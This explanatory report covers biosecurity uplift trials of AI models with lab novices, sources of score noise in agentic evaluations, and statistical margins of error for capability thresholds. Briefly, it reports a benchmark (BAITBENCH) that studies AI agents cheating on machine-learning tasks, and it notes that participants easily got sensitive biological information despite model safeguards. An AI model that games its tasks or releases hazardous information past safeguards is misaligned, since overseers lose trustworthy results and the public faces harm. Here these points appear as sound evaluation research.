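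None of these participants had to keep cells alive, find the right bottle or operate an unfamiliar machine, so the study's results apply only to planning and analysis.

### Novices at the bench

In 2025, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a small pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). They asked the employees to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five people could use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one person without it.

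Even if ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper reports three out of five for the comparison group, but the individual attempts it describes include only two successes. With five people in each group, that discrepancy changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so some of the successes in both groups were partly due to that help.

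Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the studies will nearly always be too small. They would rather record in detail where people get stuck and how they use the model. That is a good way to learn how uplift happens, but a developer deciding about a threshold also needs to know how large the uplift is, which ten detailed case histories cannot show.

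*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A computer program randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had access to equipment and were given goals, but no instructions on how to reach them. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

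The trial had five tasks, which together resembled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, cloning, and producing a harmless virus. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose the share of people who completed all three as the main outcome.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
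| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.60) |
| Estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The intervals for growing cells are approximate and follow from the counts. A ratio above 1 favours the people with models.

### Four completions against five

The main result depends on nine people. One more completion in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. If Hong and colleagues reran the trial with new participants, chance alone would typically change the number of completions in each group by about two.

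Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. A separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the planned difference. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 320 per group with a conventional test, or about 250 with the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, which looks only for an improvement. They calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed an effect of that size.

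This is why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift". A result fails to reach significance when chance could easily have produced it, which can happen because the treatment does nothing or because the trial is too small to detect its effect. Here the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without them.

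The trial gives good evidence against very large effects. At the top of the interval, the completion rate would rise from 6.6% to about 17%. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold uplift would mean a completion rate of 33%, far above anything the 2025 data support. A developer worried about an effect that large could take some comfort from the trial, at least for the models and users it tested, but the trial does not rule out a doubling of the completion rate.

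Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that access to the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. (The upper end of this interval matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all. That is a reason to expect modest uplift, but Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing the results, and its estimates for tasks with few successes draw partly on the tasks with many.

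A gain of 1.42 times at each of three independent steps would compound to 2.9 times for the whole sequence. The estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The models did not help equally with every step, and people with access to them finished the cloning task slightly less often than people without it.

The evidence that the models helped was clearer for partial progress. The group with models had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than winning 21 of 22 coin tosses, because anyone who gets far through a task has also passed its earlier steps, so one strong participant raises the count at many steps. When Hong and colleagues analysed each task with a method that allows for this, the probability that the models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%. The group with models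 also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The significant result for cell growth among regular attenders also suggests that the models helped, although Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater chance that one would be significant by luck.

The trial also shows that bench tasks are hard to choose. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because if most people succeed anyway, there is little room to measure uplift. The core sequence met that standard, but almost nobody completed it with AI either. To separate the groups well, a task has to be very hard without the model and manageable with it, and researchers may not know which tasks qualify until they have run the trial.

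### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

Models that beat virologists on written questions gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. This may be because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find difficult to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which is consistent with this explanation because video can show what good technique and healthy cells look like.

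Hands-on skill was not the only problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. It concentrates on the cloning task, where participants had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA to use before joining them. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people in the group with models requested the right materials. Only 12 went on to make the right product, which suggested that most had failed at the bench.

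The laboratory notebooks show that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using both the right pieces and a suitable method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% for all 56. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 59%. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful than the rest, so the others might have done worse even with a correct plan.

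The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. A biology test with well-formed questions can miss this, because the 2025 models were much less reliable when participants worded their questions badly. The reanalysis does not show that the models' advice was worse than what people found on the internet. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates.

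Hong and colleagues also consider whether participants used the models poorly. All of them had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This comparison was not randomised, so people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a real benefit.

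### Newer models without a newer trial

Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out. Participants relied on models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 until they received GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

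Their figures allow a rough guess at how much this could matter. If all 60 people in the model group who requested cloning materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished that task instead of 12. This is probably too high, since it assumes that the others were just as capable at the bench. It also covers only cloning. Producing the virus was difficult too, and would limit more people once cloning became easier. Astra's low score on full cloning protocols suggests that newer models still make serious planning mistakes, even if they would avoid the ones in this trial.

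No newer randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work seems to have appeared. In September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still cited the 2025 trial on what novices could do in a laboratory, alongside the fourfold gain on computer tasks. The contrast suggests that computer tests overstate how much AI helps novices in the laboratory, but the two studies also differ in their participants, tasks and measures.

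To learn whether a benchmark score predicts uplift, researchers would need both the score and the measured uplift for each of several models. The 2025 trial produced only one uplift estimate for a mixture of models, because participants could switch between models freely and received new ones partway through. If a developer's new model scores 20 points higher on a virology test, there is no measured relationship for estimating how many more people would succeed at the lab work.

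METR proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks, which developers would continue to run on each new model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench. Finding people who could run the trial was a bigger obstacle than money, because setting it up took four people more than a year. The proposal also depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after release if a trial's results are worrying. They cannot do that once they have published a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, so they would need the laboratory evidence before such a release.

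More independent research would also help, because SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test and its staff took part in the ABC-Bench study, the study of novices at a desk and the reanalysis of the bench trial. A mistaken assumption about what matters in the laboratory could affect all four, though this overlap is no reason to think the results are wrong.

### Between a harmless virus and a weapon

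Even a large trial with current models would measure success at substitute tasks, which is not sufficient for causing harm. The virus in the 2025 trial does not cause disease, and Hong and colleagues kept the tasks unconnected so that the products of one could not be used to make something dangerous. Participants therefore never had to combine the steps into one project. They also worked with a simplified version of cloning, in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock. A real attacker would have to obtain equipment and supplies without attracting attention, then produce enough of the agent and spread it.

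Other differences could make the trial underestimate the danger. Participants stopped after eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. An attacker would face none of these limits. METR adds that other people may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial held soon after the model's release would miss their effect.

The models in the trial also ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. This is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but the results may overstate the help an attacker would get from the public version. The overstatement may be small, because 89.6% of participants in the desk study reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

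Finally, the bench trials cover only novices. METR points out that they do not address whether AI could help a team of experts design a new weapon, which is closer to what Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers. A trial of that kind would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established procedure for judging a novel design. The research itself would also be more dangerous, so the stand-in task would probably have to be even less like the real one.

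## Finding what makes a score change between runs

Even a well-chosen proxy test gives a slightly different score each time. Suppose the invented developer runs Model A on the same 100 tasks again, with the same scaffold, and A solves 58 instead of 62. A is now below the 60% threshold, although the model hasn't changed. The drop could come from the model's random choices, the computers that ran the test, how the developer accessed the model, or the grader. Running the test ten more times would average out the variation from some of these causes but not others.

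Researchers have measured these effects mostly on coding tests and question sets. Data from repeated runs of dangerous-capability tests are scarce, so a developer usually has to rely on estimates from other kinds of tests.

### The model's own random choices

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one.

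Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model has to fix each problem, and automated tests check the fix. They used three open models, two scaffolds and two temperatures (0 and the one recommended for each model). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

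Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For instance, the model DeepSWE-preview scored between 28.8% and 32.4% on one scaffold. The standard deviation, or typical distance between one run's score and the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is the better figure to apply to other tests, because the gap between best and worst widens as testers add runs.

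The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so on 100 tasks the median would be about 3.4 points. Two runs of Model A would then differ by at least 7 points, A's lead over B, about one time in seven. The standard error of 5 points already includes this noise, along with the luck of which 100 tasks the developer wrote. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centric model, gives similar figures. Almost 90% of its results varied by less than a point over three runs, but on a set of 100 questions the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2.

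Setting the temperature to 0 does not stop scores from varying between runs. In six comparisons by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation never fell, and in four it rose. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on how the server divides the work and which other requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. On one scaffold at temperature 0, the model Devstral-2 solved 35% of the tasks in one attempt, but about 60% at least once in five attempts.

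Temperature 0 can also lower a model's score. DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% on one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% on the other, while the other two models' averages changed little. A developer that chose temperature 0 to get a repeatable score could therefore underestimate a model by 11 to 15 points and still get scores that vary between runs.

### How a small difference grows

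A model reads each token it produces before producing the next, so one different token can change everything that follows. DeepSWE-preview's runs typically diverge by the fifth token at its recommended temperature and by the 56th at temperature 0.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B was working on Django, a tool for building websites. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. The first run then looked for a particular piece of code, which led it to search a single file. It put its new code in the wrong place and broke the file. The second run looked over the source code more generally, which led it to search a whole directory. It found the right place and passed.

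Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier because small differences have more time to grow. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and most early differences do not change the result. Given five attempts at each task on the scaffold where it did best, Devstral-2 would solve about 49% of the tasks every time and 24% never. Runs nearly always diverge early, but only the remaining 27% of tasks would have mixed results.

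The noise therefore comes from borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports a similar pattern for one model over five runs. The model passed 15 of 32 test cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran ten models five times each on 28 particle-physics software tasks. The result changed at least once in 49 of the 280 model-task pairs, but the standard deviation of a model's average score was only about 1.3 points because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others.

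Flips between pass and fail cancel out less well in small groups of tasks. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, reports that 11.5% of 980 tasks flipped across two runs of the same model at temperature 0. If 12 of Model A's 100 tasks flipped, each equally likely to go either way, its score would typically move by 3 or 4 points. But WatchPoint's projects averaged only about 20 tasks, and in the worst case for another model, the score on one project fell from 60% to 25%. A developer that follows the earlier advice to report a score for each step of an attack, with 20 tasks per step, can expect swings like this on some steps.

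Repeating runs reduces the effect of this kind of noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median noise level, a tester needs nine runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference. By the same formula, four runs each of Models A and B would usually be enough to detect a true 7-point difference on the invented test, but they would not show that A's lead extends beyond those 100 tasks.

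### Memory limits and crashes

When a model has to write and run programs in a test, the limits of the computer it uses can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how the company discovered this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of computer errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

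The test's designers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each task that amount and shut it down as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns. To measure the difference, Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks at six levels of resources, from the strict limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points.

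Giving runs up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that level made the test easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4, so preventing crashes would explain less than half of the gain even if every run it saved had succeeded. The rest came from approaches that only work with plenty of memory.

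One of the tasks, for example, involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science software. Under a tight limit, the installation runs out of memory before they start on the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The memory limit can therefore change which of two models scores higher, as well as each model's score.

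The effect is smaller when tasks need less memory. Anthropic also gave a model ten attempts at each of 227 SWE-bench problems, and the model scored 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory.

More runs under the same resource limit would lower scores in the same way. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the shutdown limit separately, but close enough that scores at the two levels are indistinguishable. On Terminal-Bench, a shutdown limit of three times the recommended amount met that standard. A developer trying to rule out a dangerous capability has a reason to allow more resources, since an attacker can rent a bigger machine. Developers should also count crashes separately from ordinary failures, as they should with badly formatted commands.

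Anthropic has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it has not measured the effect. A tester who does every run on one busy afternoon could get consistently low scores. Spreading the runs over several days would average out the effect.

### Prompts and hosting companies

Testers often write their own instructions for the same set of questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch saw similar variation when it kept the settings the same. This is weak evidence that the prompt made no difference, because a test of that size could easily miss an effect of 2 or 3 points.

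Prompts sometimes affect scores. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the Chinese model's maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt from its developer. That prompt only specified how the model should set out its explanation, answer and confidence.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Once a developer has published a model's weights, many companies may sell access to it. Epoch tested several such models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs each, and scores differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. Others rejected requests because too many had arrived, or cut responses off at a lower limit than they advertised. In one case, the setting for how much the model should reason never reached the host, so the model performed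 the same at all three levels. Hosts had more trouble with newer models, which evaluators most want to test.

Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. This is a sensible way to compare hosts but would be a poor way to measure a model, and Epoch normally removes such errors before publishing a score.

The format in which a tester's software sends requests can change the score. Epoch cites OpenAI's claim that its newer format improves SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 3%, and the developer MiniMax's claim of a 23-point gain on tau-bench, where the model helps a simulated customer. Both companies were describing their own products, so these figures need independent checks.

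Most of these faults lower scores, which makes them especially risky for a developer trying to show that a model is safe. CAISI avoided the hosts by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers. It then reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Outside testers cannot run a closed model on their own servers, but they can search the records for empty, cut-off and rejected answers before counting any as failures.

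### Graders who disagree

Many safety tests need a person or another AI model to judge what happened, and two judges may disagree about the same run. A program that checks for a flag avoids this problem because it gives the same answer every time.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would cheat on machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the evidence from 1,258 runs and decided whether each one involved cheating. They agreed on 93.6% of the runs.

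Agreement was lower on the hardest of the three tasks to judge. The data in that task were random, so no honest method could reliably score above 50%, and the judges had to decide when a higher score was more than luck. Claude flagged 11.7% of the 420 runs and GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0%. They agreed on 86.4% of the runs, but they would have agreed on about 72% if they had flagged runs at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.52.

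Prasad and colleagues found that the two judges used different standards to tell luck from cheating, so more runs would not shrink that 9-point gap. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the same study, people labeled some runs, mostly difficult ones. The two AI judges agreed on 23 of these runs, but they matched the human label on only 18 of those 23. Because the runs were unusually hard, this does not show how often the judges are wrong overall.

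Human graders also disagree with one another. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes research by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology on ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensive content. The researchers ran simulations based on five real sets of ratings and found that the usual three to five raters per example are often too few to compare models reliably. Capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten raters per example. Testers who only need the majority's verdict do better to spend the same money on more examples with a few raters each.

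A developer could have a second judge mark a sample of runs and ask an expert to settle the disagreements. The developer should also write down the rule for borderline cases and use the same judge for every model it compares. If Claude had judged Model A and GPT-5.4 had judged Model B, the difference between the judges alone could have created a gap as large as the one between the models.

### Repeat runs on dangerous-capability tests

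The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of the few repeat results on simulated cyberattacks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 30%, a tester who made only three attempts would have a 34% chance of seeing no successes.

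A newer version of the model later completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer version completed a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

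Low success rates are especially easy to miss. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. If the agencies had stopped after five, they would have had an even chance of seeing no success, and they might have concluded that the model couldn't complete the attack.

Their report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, but two weeks earlier CAISI had reported 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If the newer score is about as precise, the gap is twice what noise would typically produce. Some detail of the test set-up may have changed, but the agencies do not explain the gap.

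On shorter cyber tasks, AISI often averages several attempts. For example, its comparison of open and closed models used five attempts at each of 70 tasks. If those tasks are as noisy as SWE-bench, about 2 points of run-to-run noise would remain. AISI cautions in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of cyber risks, uses only one run per model and gives no margins of error, because of limited resources. The paper argues that averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of any single result, which is true of the overall score but much less so of scores for small categories. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, uses four runs per task and reports how often an attack succeeds at least once in one, two, three or four runs. These rates are more useful when a single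 success would do serious harm.

### What repeated runs can average out

A memory limit, a faulty host or a lenient judge causes a systematic error, which more runs do not remove. Testers can sometimes vary a choice that would otherwise stay fixed. For example, if they use a different reasonable prompt in each run, the average no longer depends on one person's wording.

To find a fixed effect, a tester has to change one setting at a time and compare the scores, but noise makes these comparisons uncertain too. On the invented developer's 100 tasks, detecting a 3-point effect of a new prompt would take about 20 runs with each prompt. Checking the records for crashes and empty answers takes much less work and should come first.

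| What changes | Where it was measured | Size in percentage points | Do more runs average it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices, best to worst of ten runs | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 2.2 to 6.0 | Yes |
| Random choices, standard deviation | The same test | 0.7 to 1.8 | Yes |
| Random choices, standard deviation | A set of 100 questions (*Jais 3*) | 3.1 on average, up to 4.2 | Yes |
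| Random choices, standard error after ten attempts | 32-step cyberattack, 3 successes (AISI) | About 14 | Yes, but slowly |
| Temperature 0 instead of the recommended setting | SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 11 to 15 | No |
| Strict resource limit or none | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Anthropic) | 6 | No |
| Usual memory or five times as much | SWE-bench, 227 tasks (Anthropic) | 1.54 | No |
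| Time of day | Noticed but not measured (Anthropic) | Unknown | Only if the runs are on different days and at different times |
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA-Diamond, 198 questions (Epoch AI) | Up to 6, not statistically significant | The noise, but not any real effect of the settings |
| With or without the developer's prompt | Three maths tests, GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | Roughly 5 to 10 | No |
| Format of requests to the model | Developers' own claims (Epoch AI) | Up to 3 on one test, 23 on another | No |
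| Choice of AI judge | Hardest task to judge, 420 runs (Prasad and colleagues) | 9 | No |

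## Calculating the margin of error

Even after a developer has dealt with crashes, faulty hosts and inconsistent graders, chance still affects the score through which tasks its staff happened to write and how the model happened to answer them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the method many testers now use to calculate a margin of error that accounts for this chance. The method treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar tasks. The true score is the average the model would get on the whole pool.

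### From 62 solved tasks to an interval

Suppose that Model A has a chance p of solving a task drawn at random from the pool. A solved task scores 1, which is 1 − p above the average, and a failed task scores 0, which is p below it. The variance is the average squared distance from the average, so it equals p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent tasks divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

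standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The developer does not know p, so it uses the measured score instead. For Model A, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. With enough tasks, the possible scores form a bell curve around the true score, and 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard errors of it. A's margin of error is therefore 9.5 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 52.5% to 71.5%. The same steps give B an interval of 45.2% to 64.8%.

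| Tasks, each run once | Standard error (points) | Margin of error (points) | 95% interval for a score of 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.7 | 19.0 | 43.0% to 81.0% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 52.5% to 71.5% |
| 400 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 57.2% to 66.8% |
| 1,600 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 59.6% to 64.4% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Even with 1,600 tasks, the interval around a score of 62% would include the developer's 60% threshold. Excluding the threshold would take about 2,300 tasks.

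The formula only works for tasks that a model either passes or fails. If a test gives partial credit, the tester should use the variance of the actual scores, which is smaller than the pass/fail variance for the same average. Miller points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the pass/fail formula for fractional scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

The bell curve is a poor approximation when a test has very few tasks or the score is close to 0% or 100%, so results from ten or fewer runs need other methods. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library that includes one common alternative, the Wilson interval. The choice of method hardly matters for a score like A's, whose Wilson interval runs from 52.2% to 70.9%.

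### What repeated runs buy

Each task has its own chance of being one that A solves on a given run. It might be 95% for an easy break-in and 10% for a hard one. Miller uses this to split the variance of the score into two parts:

variance = (variation in the chances from task to task + average randomness of the answers) / n

Running every task K times and averaging the results divides the second part by K but leaves the first part unchanged, because the developer still has only the tasks its staff wrote.

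In Miller's example, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the randomness of the answers adds 1/6. With K runs per task, the total variance is (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance with one run. The table shows the effect for a test of 100 tasks and compares it with using the same number of runs on new tasks.

| Runs per task | Variance, relative to one run | Margin with 100 tasks (points) | Margin if every run used a new task (points) |
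|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 67% | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 50% | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 40% | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 33% | 5.7 | 0 |

Running the 100 tasks forever would tell the developer no more about the pool than running 300 tasks once.

Real tasks are rarely spread so evenly. Bjarnason and colleagues' measurements on coding tasks suggested that randomness in a model's answers alone would move a score on 100 tasks by about 3.4 points. If that holds for A, this randomness accounts for about half of the variance, and even unlimited repeats would shrink A's margin only from 9.5 points to about 7, which would leave the threshold well inside the interval.

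New tasks usually cost more than new runs, though, because somebody has to design, build and check them. If a new task costs as much as w runs, a developer gets the most precise result for a given budget by running each task about √(w × r) times, where r is the randomness of the answers divided by the variation between tasks. In Miller's example r is 2, so if a new task costs as much as 50 runs, the developer should run each task about ten times.

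A tester who runs 100 tasks four times should average the results for each task, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. A common mistake is to put n = 400 into the formula. That would give A a margin of 4.8 points, which is too narrow because four attempts at one task are not four independent tasks.

When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, the tester can use the probability the model gave to the correct answer as the score. This takes less computation and eliminates the randomness of the answers. It does not work for long tasks, such as spending an hour breaking into a machine.

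Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness. Suppose a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 it always gives the likelier answer, so it is certain to pass or certain to fail each question. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for a single run at the normal temperature, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 instead, the model's average score rises from 67% to 75%.

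Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found much the same pattern in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from the choice of questions at 0.2 and from randomness in the answers at 0.8.

### Tasks that resemble one another

The standard formula assumes that the result on each task is independent of the others. Suppose the developer's staff saved time by building 20 practice machines and writing five tasks for each. If A solves one task on a machine, it probably has a better chance at the other four, because they share an operating system and perhaps a weakness. If the five nearly always succeeded or failed together, A would in effect have faced 20 tasks, and its margin would be about 21 points instead of 9.5. With a correlation of 0.25 between tasks on the same machine,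 the variance would double and the margin would be about 13.5 points.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For each pair of tasks in the same group, the tester multiplies together the two scores' differences from the overall average. The tester then adds up these products, counting each pair in both orders, and divides by n² to get the correction to the variance. When related tasks tend to score on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

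Miller applied the method to three public tests, using results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same maths problems in several languages.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
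| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones. The three ratios differ so much that a tester has to calculate the correction rather than guess it from the size of the groups. With only a few groups, the clustered standard error is a rough estimate, so a test built on five practice machines would have an uncertain margin of error whatever method the tester used.

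### Comparing Model A with Model B

The developer may also want to know whether A is more capable than B, for instance because it has already decided which safeguards B needs. A scored 7 points higher. If the models had attempted different tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores would be the sum of the two variances, so its standard error would be √(4.85² + 4.97²), or 6.9 points. The 95% interval for the difference would be 7 ± 13.6, or −6.6 to 20.6 points.

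But A and B attempted the same tasks, so a hard set would have lowered both scores. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by looking at the difference on each task. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | B solved it | B failed it |
|---|---|---|
| A solved it | 48 | 14 |
| A failed it | 7 | 31 |

Each task now gets a score of +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.07 and the variance is 0.14 + 0.07 − 0.07², or 0.205. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.5 points, so A's lead is 7 ± 8.9 points, or −1.9 to 15.9. The interval is a third narrower than before, without the developer running any extra tasks.

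The interval still includes zero. McNemar's test, which Chandrahas's library also offers, ignores the 79 tasks on which the models agreed and leads to the same conclusion. If A and B were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of the other 21 tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 7 would occur about 19% of the time.

The same 7-point lead can be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many tasks the models disagree about:

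| Only A solved | Only B solved | 95% interval for A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 2.0 to 12.0 |
| 14 | 7 | −1.9 to 15.9 |
| 30 | 23 | −7.2 to 21.2 |

A reader with only the two published scores cannot tell these cases apart, so Miller asks developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. In the 14-to-7 case, the correlation is 0.58.

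Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a poor way to tell whether their scores differ significantly. At scores like these, the intervals stop overlapping only when one model leads by more than 19 points. But a lead of about 14 points would be significant even if the models had attempted different tasks, and about 9 points would be enough with the pairing above. So two intervals can overlap by half their width even when the difference is significant. If the 95% intervals do not overlap, though, the difference is always significant.

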